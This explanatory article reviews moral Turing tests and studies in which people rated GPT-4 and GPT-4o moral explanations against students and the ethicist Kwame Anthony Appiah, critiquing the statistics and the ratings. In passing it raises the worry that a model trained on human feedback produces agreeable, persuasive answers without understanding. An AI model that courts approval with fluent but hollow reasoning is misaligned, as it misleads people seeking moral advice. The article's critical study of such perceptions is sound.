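# Moral Turing tests and what high ratings of AI moral explanations show

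## What is a moral Turing test?

In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's answers to moral questions from a person's. In a variant, the comparative moral Turing test, judges say whose answers are morally better, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed both tests in 2000. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried adapted forms of both on OpenAI's GPT-4, and knew of no earlier systematic trial. GPT-4 is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Other researchers have since compared language models with ordinary adults and with a professional ethicist.

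### Turing's imitation game

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought it would be absurd to settle the question by opinion poll, which would be possible if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think". In the game, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer that pretends to be a person. The interrogator may raise almost any subject and at the end must say which player is the computer. Turing proposed that a computer that does well in this game can think.

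Turing did not specify how to score his test. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes three criteria that commentators have used. Some take the pass mark from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the computer after five minutes of questions. Others require the computer to convince interrogators more often than chance would allow. A third group uses the parlour game on which Turing based his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and checks whether interrogators are wrong as often with the computer as with the man. Proudfoot also stresses that Turing treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because an intelligent machine might play badly. In mid-2024 she judged that no reported trial had kept to Turing's conditions. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?*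 reports that in March 2025 researchers announced that a language model had passed.

### The proposal of Allen, Varner and Zinser

Anyone building a moral machine needs a way to tell whether they have succeeded, but moral philosophers disagree on the standard. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, sketch the disagreement. Classical utilitarians judge an act only by its consequences, not by the intentions behind it. Kant judges an act by the reasons for it, and holds that a moral act comes from a sense of duty that the agent has reached by reasoning. A utilitarian and a Kantian could therefore reach opposite judgments of the same act by a machine.

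Allen, Varner and Zinser tried to avoid this dispute the way Turing had avoided defining thinking. They kept his game but restricted the conversation to morality. The judges only have to identify the machine, so nobody has to say what makes a moral answer correct. The machine passes if the judges cannot identify it more often than chance, which is half the time with one person and one machine. Allen, Varner and Zinser wrote that, by this criterion, a machine that passes is a moral agent.

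They soon had a reservation about this test, because a conversation gives a great deal of weight to the ability to put moral judgments into words. A Kantian might accept that, since Kant placed so much importance on reasoning. But many people regard young children, and some regard dogs, as moral agents of a sort, although neither can explain what they do. So the three authors sketched a version based on conduct, which *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) presents alongside the conversational one. In this version, judges read pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with every clue to the agents' identity removed. As before, the machine fails if the judges identify it more often than chance.

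A worse problem with this version is that judges might recognise the machine because it behaves better than a person would. For example, it might never lose its temper or favour its friends. It would then fail the test for behaving well. The paper concluded that being hard to tell from a person was the wrong thing to measure.

Allen, Varner and Zinser introduced the comparative test to fix a flaw in the original test, in which judges guess which agent is the human and which is the machine. In the comparative test, judges instead say whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other. The machine passes as long as they do not report it as the less moral one, so a tie is a pass. This test was introduced for descriptions of actions, but the same flaw occurs with written answers, and Aharoni and colleagues applied the comparative rule to short written answers about why an act is or is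 not wrong.

### One set of answers, two results

Suppose twenty judges each read pairs of answers to ten moral questions, such as whether to tell a dying friend that her business has failed. One answer in each pair comes from a person and the other from a machine. The person writes quickly and tends to see one side. The machine's answers consider everyone the decision affects, include the case against their own conclusion, and have no spelling mistakes.

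The judges first say which answer in each pair is morally better, without knowing that a machine is involved. In 200 judgments, they favour the machine's answer 130 times, the person's 50 times and neither 20 times, so the machine comfortably passes the comparative test. The experimenter then tells them that a machine wrote half of the answers and asks them to pick those out from the same, unchanged pairs. They are right 160 times out of 200. Guessing would give about 100 correct picks and would hardly ever reach 120, so the machine fails the moral Turing test.

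The opposite result is also possible, where a machine passes the moral Turing test but fails the comparative one. Suppose the machine's answers are plainly worse than the person's, and all the judges notice. Half of them think computers are morally crude, so they correctly attribute the worse answers to the machine. The rest think computers reason better than people do, so they wrongly attribute the better answers to it. Together they score about 100 out of 200. To identify the author, a judge has to see a difference between the answers and also hold a correct belief about which kind of author produces which kind of answer. Source detection, the task of saying whether a person or a machine wrote a given answer, is therefore a poor guide to how good the judges think the answers are.

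### What still worried the authors

Allen, Varner and Zinser thought the comparative test still had problems. One was that a machine could pass on its total despite a serious failure on one question. In the example above, the person won 50 of the 200 judgments. Suppose 18 of those 50 came from a single question, on which the machine recommended covering up a serious injury. The machine would still pass. They considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not do worse in any single pair. This rule would catch the cover-up, but it would also make the result depend heavily on which questions the experimenter happened to choose.

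The stricter rule still uses a person as the standard. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, reports the worry that people often act immorally, and in ways that we might not accept from our machines. Matching such a person is not much of an achievement. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that a machine should have to outperform people, and they describe the comparative test as a way to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. That requires much more than the original rule, under which a machine as bad as a bad person passes. The choice of human opponent matters just as much, because beating a careful adult shows more than beating a hurried student, yet the pass rule is the same for both.

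The repair also removed an attraction of the moral Turing test, which was that judges could take part without any shared standard of right and wrong. In the comparative test, judges have to decide which answer is morally better, and they use their own standards to do so. A popular but mistaken answer can therefore beat a sound but unpopular one. With a large panel of judges, the test comes close to an opinion poll on who is more moral, although Turing had refused to let an opinion poll decide what "thinking" means.

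Later critics go further and argue that no test of this kind is enough. Thomas and Hussain object that someone can be good at judging whether acts are right or wrong and still never do the right ones. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, would rather verify how a system reaches its decisions.

### Verdicts, reasons and wording

An answer to a moral question has a verdict, such as "this act is wrong", and a justification, which is the set of reasons offered for the verdict. A single rating combines the two. Yet two answers can share a verdict and have very different justifications, and a justification can be good or bad in more than one way.

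Aharoni and colleagues showed their participants a pair of answers about a robbery in which a man who wants money for drugs follows a stranger into an alley and points a gun at him. A university student wrote one answer and GPT-4 wrote the other. Both answers describe the act as wrong. The student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", that the victim suffered whether or not the gun went off, and that the robber had bad intentions from the start, since he took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4's answer describes the threat as "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and adds that spending the money on drugs prolongs a cycle of addiction and harm.

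GPT-4's answer reads better. It has 58 words to the student's 46, makes two points in order, and names what the robber violated. The student's answer is looser and describes the victim as hard-working, a detail that is not in the scenario. In substance, though, the two are close, since both rest on what the robber did to the victim and what he wanted the money for. The student's remark about the trigger is arguably the sharpest point in either answer, because it explains why a threat is wrong even when no shot follows. The most elaborate part of GPT-4's answer, on the cycle of addiction, adds little to the moral explanation, since robbing a stranger at gunpoint to pay the rent would be about as bad.

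GPT-4's answer shows more articulacy, the ability to put a verdict and its reasons into clear words. Articulacy is different from moral competence, which is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it well and reach sound judgments for the right reasons. The last condition excludes people who are right only by luck. Someone who returns a lost wallet only because a policeman is watching has done the right thing, but we would not trust that person with a wallet when no one was watching. DeBaets makes a similar condition part of the meaning of "moral", which she says requires a "non-accidental orientation toward the good".

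Being articulate and being morally competent often go together in people, which is partly why we listen to someone who explains a hard decision well. A person who has thought a problem through usually has more to say about it and says it in better order. But a kind and sensible person may be unable to explain why an action is wrong, and a practised speaker can defend a bad decision eloquently. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm hoped that a moral Turing test would bring out the principles behind morally correct action, whereas Turing's own game had measured "skills of articulation". It is hard to see how a test made up of written answers could do that without further controls, because the judges learn about the author's moral judgment only through the author's wording.

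A comparative test measures perceived quality, which is how good judges think an answer is, rather than how good it is. In the robbery case, one judge may prefer GPT-4's answer because it brings in the victim's rights, a relevant moral consideration, and another may prefer it because it sounds educated. The totals don't distinguish between these two reasons.

How much a favourable total proves depends on how one thinks such tests work. Proudfoot sets out three readings of Turing's original game. On a behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, so a machine that succeeds thinks. On an inductive reading, success is evidence about what goes on inside the machine. On the reading that Proudfoot herself has defended, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as to a thinking thing, so whether it thinks depends partly on us. Applied to morals, the behaviourist reading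 implies that anyone whose answers people admire is a competent moral judge, and few of us would accept that about a charming swindler. The third reading is awkward too, because the same author would gain or lose moral competence with every change of audience. The inductive reading is the easiest to defend, but the strength of the evidence depends on which rival explanations it excludes, and raters may prefer an answer for several reasons: sounder reasoning, smoother sentences, greater length, or a verdict they already held.

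## Did people rate GPT-4's moral explanations above those of students?

They did, though by a modest margin. Aharoni and colleagues showed a panel of US adults ten pairs of short moral explanations, one in each pair by a student and one by GPT-4, without at first saying that a machine had written any of them. The panel preferred GPT-4's explanations on seven of ten measures, but on those seven it still preferred the student's in roughly four comparisons in ten. When the researchers then revealed that a machine had written half of the explanations, participants correctly identified those 71 per cent of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative moral Turing test, which is based on ratings, but failed the moral Turing test because participants could tell which explanations it had written. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, but researchers still cite and dispute the study.

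### How the researchers obtained the answers

Each of the ten scenarios describes somebody breaking a rule. Five are moral transgressions, which usually harm someone: robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, hitting a pizza delivery boy, shooting a dog, setting a fire and misusing a credit card. The other five only break a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant or, for a man, wearing a skirt to the office. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, psychologists test whether someone can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three pass this test reliably. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair would still be wrong.

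For the human answers, 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained "in a few sentences" why they thought each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then checked whether each answer had at least 150 characters, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also recorded how much they agreed with it and rated its quality as high, medium or low. A third rater broke ties, and the highest-ranked answers went into the study.

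GPT-4 received the same questions. Its replies were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to answer as directly as possible and in no more than 600 characters. They used its first reply to each scenario. These replies still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and even GPT-4's shortest answer was longer than the average student's. The researchers kept this difference because they wanted answers like those ordinary users see, but they varied the line spacing to make it less obvious. They also corrected the grammar in both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost every GPT-4 answer.

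Some of these choices helped the students. GPT-4's first attempt was compared with the best answers from a class of 68, and the corrections removed mistakes that might have made a student look careless. Other features helped GPT-4. Its answers had 25 per cent more room for reasons, and students who have to write a few sentences on each of ten scenarios have little incentive to revise them. It is hard to say which side gained more.

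### How the blind rating worked

Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish the survey and 13 failed a check on attention or comprehension, which left 286 for analysis. The abstract gives 299, which includes the 13 who failed the check. The sample resembled the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, and about half had at least a bachelor's degree.

Participants saw the two answers in each pair side by side, without labels, and answered ten questions about them. Some questions were about the answers, such as which one the participant agreed with more. Others were about the responders, such as which one was more virtuous or the better person. Participants could choose either answer or "no preference" for each question. Each person judged ten pairs, making 100 comparisons in total.

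This was a blind rating, meaning that participants did not know who or what had written the answers. To check that it had stayed blind, the researchers asked participants afterward which group they thought had written the answers: high school students, undergraduates, graduate students in philosophy or some other source. Just over half chose undergraduates, and only seven people guessed that a machine had written some of the answers. More may have suspected a machine, because the list did not include that option and participants had to type it in. Still, many more would have had to suspect one for this to explain the results.

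Participants rated how much they had talked to a chatbot in the past month at an average of 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they were not heavy users. People who read machine-written text every day might recognise it without a hint, in which case the same procedure would not produce blind ratings.

### Results on the ten measures

For each measure, the researchers scored a choice of GPT-4's answer as −1, the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0, then added up the scores for the ten pairs. Each participant's total could range from −10 to +10, with negative totals favouring GPT-4. Someone who chose GPT-4's answer on six pairs and the student's on four would score −2, as would someone who chose GPT-4's on two pairs and had no preference on the other eight.

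The scores are easier to read as percentages. If each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each side, a mean of −2.10 on agreement corresponds to 60.5 per cent of the votes for GPT-4 and 39.5 per cent for the students. The table shows the other means converted in the same way.

| Measure | Median score | Mean score | GPT-4's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −3.0 | −2.96 | 64.8% |
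| More rational | −2.0 | −2.40 | 62.0% |
| Agree with it more | −2.0 | −2.10 | 60.5% |
| More trustworthy | −1.0 | −1.54 | 57.7% |
| More virtuous | −1.0 | −1.17 | 55.9% |
| Fairer | −1.0 | −1.12 | 55.6% |
| Better person | −1.0 | −1.08 | 55.4% |
| Less emotional | 0 | −0.34 | 51.7% |
| Less biased | 0 | (misprinted) | about half |
| More compassionate | 0 | 0.01 | 50.0% |

On the first seven measures, the preference for GPT-4 is far too consistent to be chance. On the last three, there is no clear preference. For bias, one of those three, the article's text gives a mean of −21, which is impossible on a scale that stops at −10. The preprint by Aharoni and colleagues gives −2.1. Neither figure fits the median of 0, so it is safer to rely on the statistical test. Its p-value is 0.046, which means that a panel with no real preference would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time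 in twenty. That would normally just count as significant, but running ten tests makes a fluke more likely, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.005, and the result for bias is well above that.

GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, and less than half as large on virtue. This is roughly what one would expect if GPT-4's answers mainly sounded educated, but it isn't proof. Readers can judge an author's intelligence from a short paragraph about a robbery much more easily than they can judge the author's character. Participants might therefore reasonably choose "no preference" often on virtue, which would pull the score towards zero even if the few who did state a preference were nearly unanimous.

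The ten measures overlap, so they shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. Participants who favoured GPT-4 on one tended to favour it on others. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to a set of questions are related, of 0.82, and took this as a reason to average the ten scores into a single score for overall quality. It would also fit a halo effect, where someone forms a good impression of an answer for one reason, perhaps its vocabulary, and then rates it higher on everything else. If so, some of GPT-4's lead on virtue comes from participants finding its answers more intelligent.

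### Why the researchers call the effect large

Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality (r = −0.64), on which the median participant scored −1.40, or 57 per cent of the votes for GPT-4. The same calculation for agreement gives r = −0.59, which also counts as large. These effects are labelled large because of what r measures, though most people would not consider a lead of 57 to 43 or 60 to 40 large.

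The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by how far their scores are from zero in either direction, so the person with the weakest preference has rank 1. It then adds up the ranks separately for those who favoured GPT-4 and those who favoured the students. If the panel had no overall preference, the two totals would be about equal. The published figures imply that those who favoured GPT-4 held about 87 per cent of the combined total. This imbalance is expressed as a number, z, which was −10.88 for overall quality.

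The effect size is z divided by the square root of the number of participants. Here, that is 10.88/√286, or 0.64. Fiel Peres gives this formula in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, along with the usual convention that an effect size of 0.5 or more is large.

So r mostly reflects how many people lean the same way, and much less how far they lean. If every participant had preferred GPT-4's answer on six pairs and the student's on four, r would be at its maximum because everyone favoured GPT-4 overall, even though the students had won 40 per cent of the comparisons. In the actual results, most participants favoured GPT-4, but most of those favoured it only slightly. Fiel Peres warns that "small", "medium" and "large" are rough labels that need not match practical importance. Reynolds (2024), in *AI’s moral musings seem more convincing than humans’*, wrote that participants "strongly preferred"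 the AI's answers, which gives the wrong idea of the split.

Totals also hide differences between scenarios, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared. An overall share of 57 per cent could come from a small lead on all ten pairs, or from large leads on some and losses on others.

### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

The preference for GPT-4 was stronger on the five moral transgressions than on the five breaches of convention. On a scale from −5 to +5, the median rating for overall quality was −0.90 for the transgressions and −0.40 for the breaches of convention. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral verdicts more impartially and with more nuance than the students did. Reynolds guesses almost the reverse, that serious wrongs lend themselves to black-and-white explanations and that AI systems may be better at producing those. The study did not test either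 idea.

GPT-4's lead was smaller on the conventional scenarios than on the moral ones, which makes it more likely that participants were responding to the reasons and the wording, and not just rewarding verdicts they already held. Verdicts are more likely to differ on the conventional scenarios. People disagree about whether it is wrong for a man to wear a skirt to work, for example, but hardly anyone thinks armed robbery is acceptable. If agreement with the verdict had produced most of GPT-4's lead, the lead should have been larger there. But with only five scenarios of each kind, a few unusually good or bad answers could have produced the same pattern.

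### Picking out the machine

In the second half of the survey, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair. They showed the same pairs in a new random order and asked which answer was the chatbot's. The share of correct answers ranged from 58 per cent on the fire scenario to 82 per cent on a scenario about trying on a shirt in a store. Nine of the ten results were clearly above chance, and the fire result narrowly missed the strict threshold. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance.

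Most participants (80.1 per cent) were right on at least six of the ten pairs, though about 38 per cent would have managed that by tossing a coin. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reports that people could distinguish the AI's answers "in about 80% of cases", but that figure is the share of participants who got at least six pairs right, not the share of answers that were right. Overall, participants were right 71 per cent of the time. This is only just above the 70 per cent pass mark drawn from Turing's prediction, but these participants, unlike Turing's interrogators, could not ask questions.

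Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4's answers by their quality. Aharoni told Dolan that "people could recognize the AI because it was too good". This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't seem to be all of it, given the study's ratings. If participants had attributed to the machine whichever answer they had earlier rated as more intelligent, and guessed where they had no preference, they would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time, which is GPT-4's share of the votes on intelligence. They would have done worse using any other single measure in the table. They were right 71 per cent of the time, so they must have combined several impressions or used some clue that the ratings did not cover.

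The comparison between moral and conventional scenarios also counts slightly against the idea that people recognised the machine by the high quality of its explanations. If they had, they should have identified it more easily on the moral transgressions, where its lead was larger. They did slightly worse on those, identifying it correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the conventional scenarios.

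Length and vocabulary are the obvious alternatives. When the researchers asked participants what differences they had noticed, 70 per cent ticked word choice and 70 per cent ticked length. But participants answered only after learning that a machine was involved, and they may have been guessing at their own reasons. For example, 37 per cent ticked grammar, although the researchers had corrected the grammar in both sets.

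Participants saw no clear difference in emotion when they rated the answers blind, although *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) summarises the study as showing that people recognised GPT-4's answers by their lower emotional engagement. Once they knew about the chatbot, 58 per cent ticked emotionality as a difference, and 68 per cent described the machine's answers at least once in their written comments as more rational or less emotional. They may have looked harder the second time, and they may also have relied on the common belief that computers are cold and logical, which happened to lead them to the right answer.

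### Easy verdicts and student opponents

The study gives good evidence that a broad sample of US adults, who didn't know a machine was involved, somewhat preferred these ten answers by GPT-4 to these ten by students. It is much weaker evidence about moral competence, mainly because so many of the scenarios are easy. Nobody needs good moral judgment to see that robbing a stranger at gunpoint is wrong. When both answers in a pair reach that verdict, participants can compare only the reasons and the wording. A harder question would also have tested the verdict. For example, someone deciding whether to report a colleague's minor theft, knowing that the colleague will lose his job, has to weigh competing considerations and can get it wrong.

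Aharoni and colleagues doubt that such models have moral intelligence. They note that GPT-4 could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths can too. (The evidence on psychopaths is mixed. *Psychopaths and blame* cites a small study in which they treated too many breaches of convention as moral wrongs.) The researchers extend the comparison because GPT-4 was rated highly for rationality and intelligence but not for emotion or compassion, and they quote a saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". This extension is less convincing, because the ratings compared GPT-4 with the students, and the two tied on compassion. The tie is no more reason to liken GPT-4 to a psychopath than to liken the students to one.

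The researchers take a better reason for doubt from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for talk that aims to persuade without concern for whether it is true. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing could produce the usual reasons against robbery without understanding why they matter. On an easy question, participants might be unable to tell its answer from that of someone who does understand.

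Follow-up questions might expose a lack of understanding. In one scenario, a man wears a ripped T-shirt and shorts to his mother's funeral. A judge who could talk to the writer of an explanation might ask whether it would matter if the mother had requested the clothes, or if the man had come straight from a car accident. Understanding why the clothes might be disrespectful would let the writer work out which of these facts change the verdict. A writer who was repeating a familiar reason might not notice that it no longer applied. The study used single answers instead of dialogue because the researchers wanted to imitate a quick search-engine query, and because fixed texts allow more control.

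The study is also limited by having only one GPT-4 answer per scenario. With 286 participants, it measured opinions of these particular answers quite precisely, but the model might have given a better or worse answer on another day or to a slightly different question, and adding participants would not address that. Aharoni and colleagues recommend collecting several answers to each question, varying the wording of the question and trying other models. They also want later studies to match answer length more closely, since participants may have taken word choice and length as signs of quality. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), argues that style was behind the preference.

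People can rate an answer above a student's without being willing to act on it. The researchers warn that people might accept questionable moral advice from AI without enough thought. The worry is reasonable, but the study did not ask anyone to follow advice. The same participants averaged only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked how willing they were to consult a chatbot on a moral question. They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a person in moral intelligence, although most of them had just rated one as the more intelligent author. IEAI's *Pandora's Bots?* reports that in a June 2025 talk, Aharoni distinguished whether language models have moral intelligence from whether people perceive them as having it, and the study tested only the latter.

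Aharoni told Dolan that AI's moral reasoning now appeared "to surpass a college-educated adult", but the adults in his study were students still taking an introductory course. He said he would like to try subtler scenarios and compare several chatbots with philosophy professors. In a later comparison, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, participants rated the moral reasoning of a newer model, GPT-4o, slightly above that of an expert ethicist.

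## Do the ratings hold up against a professional ethicist?

The ratings broadly hold up, although the models' lead is small and in one comparison almost disappears. Two research groups have compared OpenAI's models with "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral questions. In one comparison, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above Appiah's on most measures. In the other, GPT-4 and Appiah received nearly the same average ratings, but people who had to choose between them picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. Few of the raters were specialists in ethics, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o.

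### GPT models against ordinary Americans and Appiah

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. One compared moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model older than GPT-4, with explanations by a representative sample of Americans. According to The Decoder's article on a 2024 preprint of the paper, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than the human ones. They also agreed with its judgments slightly more often.

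The other study used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", and 900 people rated the advice without knowing that a machine had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, there was no significant difference in nuance. *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an opinion article in Scientific American, includes nuance among the qualities on which the model scored higher, but The Decoder's account is more detailed and singles out nuance as the exception. Appiah had no clear lead in nuance, where a philosopher's training might be expected to help most.

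The models passed the comparative moral Turing test but failed the moral Turing test, because raters in both studies often recognised the machine's answers. GPT-4 had the same result against the students.

GPT models had a small lead over ordinary Americans and a similarly small one over Appiah, a well-known ethicist. Comparing the two leads doesn't show how much raters value expertise, because Appiah faced a newer model than the ordinary Americans did, and he was giving advice while they were explaining their judgments. To find that out, researchers would have to compare experts with ordinary people directly.

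Dillion, Mondal and colleagues toned down their claim before publication. Their preprint, *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* (2024), had the subtitle "GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". In the published title, the model only "rivals" the ethicist in "perceived moral expertise", and the abstract changed from "more moral" to "slightly more moral". "Rivals" suits a small difference better, but "perceived" is the more important correction because the study measured only perceived quality.

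### The same column with the style matched

In an earlier study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) took 20 dilemmas from the same column, published between May and August 2023, and asked GPT-4 for one reply to each. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report the final results, along with those of a larger experiment, in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

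To keep differences in style from driving the ratings, the researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example and told it to write three or four long paragraphs in the first person. They revised these instructions until the length and format matched Appiah's. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's averaged 343.

Raters imagined that they had written to the column. Some scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and others read both pieces and chose the more useful one. The raters were 100 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific, 69 MBA students, and 17 respondents from a panel of academics and clergy.

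The average scores were nearly equal, at a little under 5. GPT-4's estimated lead was 0.11 points, and the data rule out a lead for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point. The choices favoured GPT-4 more strongly. This is consistent with the scores, because someone who would give both replies a 5 still has to pick one, and a slight preference can decide which. The table shows the choices, with the published margins of error converted into percentages.

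| Raters | Choices made | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 517 | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Academics and clergy | 110 | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| All | 890 | 57% | 50–64% |

Meincke and colleagues write that they have established that experts judge the two kinds of advice as equally valuable. That would be the study's most impressive finding, but the data are too thin to support it. Only 11 experts chose directly between the two, and the interval is so wide that experts in general might prefer Appiah's advice by two to one, or GPT-4's by three to one. The researchers also recruited the panel mainly from their own networks. The raters were not entirely blind, since some experts and students wrote to say they suspected a machine had produced some of the advice, though almost all the participating experts said it was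 hard to guess which advice that was.

The later experiment included a blind choice between the same two sources, with 212 people from Prolific. They picked GPT-4's advice 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the earlier Prolific group. A programming error had removed most of the planned attention checks, and careless answers would pull the figure towards 50 per cent, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger, though still slight.

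### Were raters judging the advice, the conclusion or the prose?

One of GPT-4's replies shows how hard these are to separate. A 44-year-old man has a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. He has hidden it for 15 years from his spouse, a doctor who works long hours. When they met, he said he worked as a consultant. His family has always advised him to keep quiet, but the secret is weighing on him. GPT-4 encourages him to tell the truth. It acknowledges that he may have wanted to be loved for himself, and it points out that his spouse might have worked less hard with a safety net.

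GPT-4's reply is kind and fluent, and most people would probably accept its conclusion. But it overlooks parts of the letter. The man had repeatedly told the doctor that there was no need to work because his income was secure. So the doctor knew about a safety net but not its source, which weakens GPT-4's best argument. The reply also never mentions the invented job, although inventing a job is worse than keeping quiet about money. A vote for this reply could reflect its conclusion, its warmth or its phrasing.

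Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead but not all of it, according to The Decoder. Terwiesch said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that the appeal of such advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. Copying Appiah's format does not remove this problem. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and want future studies to separate them.

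*ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with ten advice columns, including "The Ethicist", on five questions from each. About 400 people each read one question with both answers, and they tended to find GPT-4's answer better, more helpful and more empathetic. GPT-4's answers were also nearly twice as long, averaging 281 words to the columnists' 142. The researchers therefore ran a second survey in which they told GPT-4 to write no more than the columnist had, and people still tended to prefer its answers. So length alone does not explain the preference, at least for advice columns in general. Only a tenth of the questions came from "The Ethicist", and many of the other columns deal with manners, work and family life.

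Raters may also have favoured GPT-4 for reaching conclusions that few people would reject. Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that its training on human feedback may have taught it to avoid controversy and be agreeable. They also point out that controversial advice does worse when scores are averaged. Suppose half the readers give an unusual answer a 7 because it changes how they see the problem, and the other half give it a 1. Its average of 4 is lower than that of a safe answer that everyone gives a 5, even though the unusual answer might have helped the letter writer more.

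Appiah's own explanation is similar. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports Terwiesch's account of an email exchange in which Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch agreed. A cultural average is often a sensible guide, because many common moral beliefs are sound. It is least reliable where most people are wrong, and in those cases a good ethicist will sometimes have to disagree with the readers.

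People do not always prefer caution, though. Meincke and colleagues told participants who had written each reply. On four dilemmas, these participants chose GPT-4 less often than other participants had before seeing any advice. One dilemma was about beachgoers who claim a spot early and then leave, and another was about the reward for returning a stolen bicycle. The researchers noticed that Appiah had given clear directions on these four, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. These dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest, so clearer directions may not fully explain the result.

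### Doubts about the raters and the column

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that he objected to the use of crowd ratings. Moral dilemmas often have no straightforward right answer, and a rater who reads quickly might reject a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of such raters is more reliable than Appiah's.

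The time participants took gives his objection some support. In the Wharton study, Prolific participants who chose between replies typically spent 29 minutes on about ten dilemmas and a short survey, or less than three minutes per dilemma. For each dilemma, they had to read a letter and two replies of more than 300 words each. Three minutes is roughly how long it takes to read that much text once, which leaves little time to look for what a reply has missed. Terwiesch and Meincke are still right to cite the time spent as evidence that people were not answering at random.

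A reader who took more time could still prefer GPT-4 for good reasons, because a newspaper column has to interest other readers as well as help the person who wrote in. GPT-4 was given, as an example, Appiah's reply about parents who plan to leave money only to children who marry suitable Jewish partners. Appiah consults a scholar of Judaism, cites the medieval philosopher Maimonides, and reports that in mainstream Jewish law even people who abandon the faith keep their right to inherit. He then argues that the plan is neither wise nor decent. This is more distinctive than anything in GPT-4's reply about the trust fund, and it gives the parents a reason from within their own tradition. But a rater looking for the most useful advice may see some of it as a digression. Terwiesch and Meincke stress that they compared GPT-4 with Appiah's newspaper writing, which is a narrower test than comparing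 it with his ability to advise someone in person.

Meincke and colleagues note that the dilemmas used by Dillion and colleagues come at least partly from the period covered by GPT-4o's training data, so GPT-4o may have already seen some of the letters along with Appiah's answers. It could then have borrowed his reasoning and expressed it in smoother or warmer language. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, a higher rating would be a poor measure of GPT-4o's own moral judgment.

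In the Wharton study, GPT-4 could not have seen the 20 dilemmas, because the version used was trained on information up to September 2021 and had not changed since March 2023. It had probably seen many of Appiah's earlier columns, however, and Terwiesch said that it had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". This is a weaker objection than if GPT-4 had seen the dilemmas themselves, because a student who has read all of Appiah's columns and can give good advice on a new problem has learned something useful from him. But the comparison cannot show how well GPT-4 would do without Appiah's columns to learn from.

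### Philosophers as opponents

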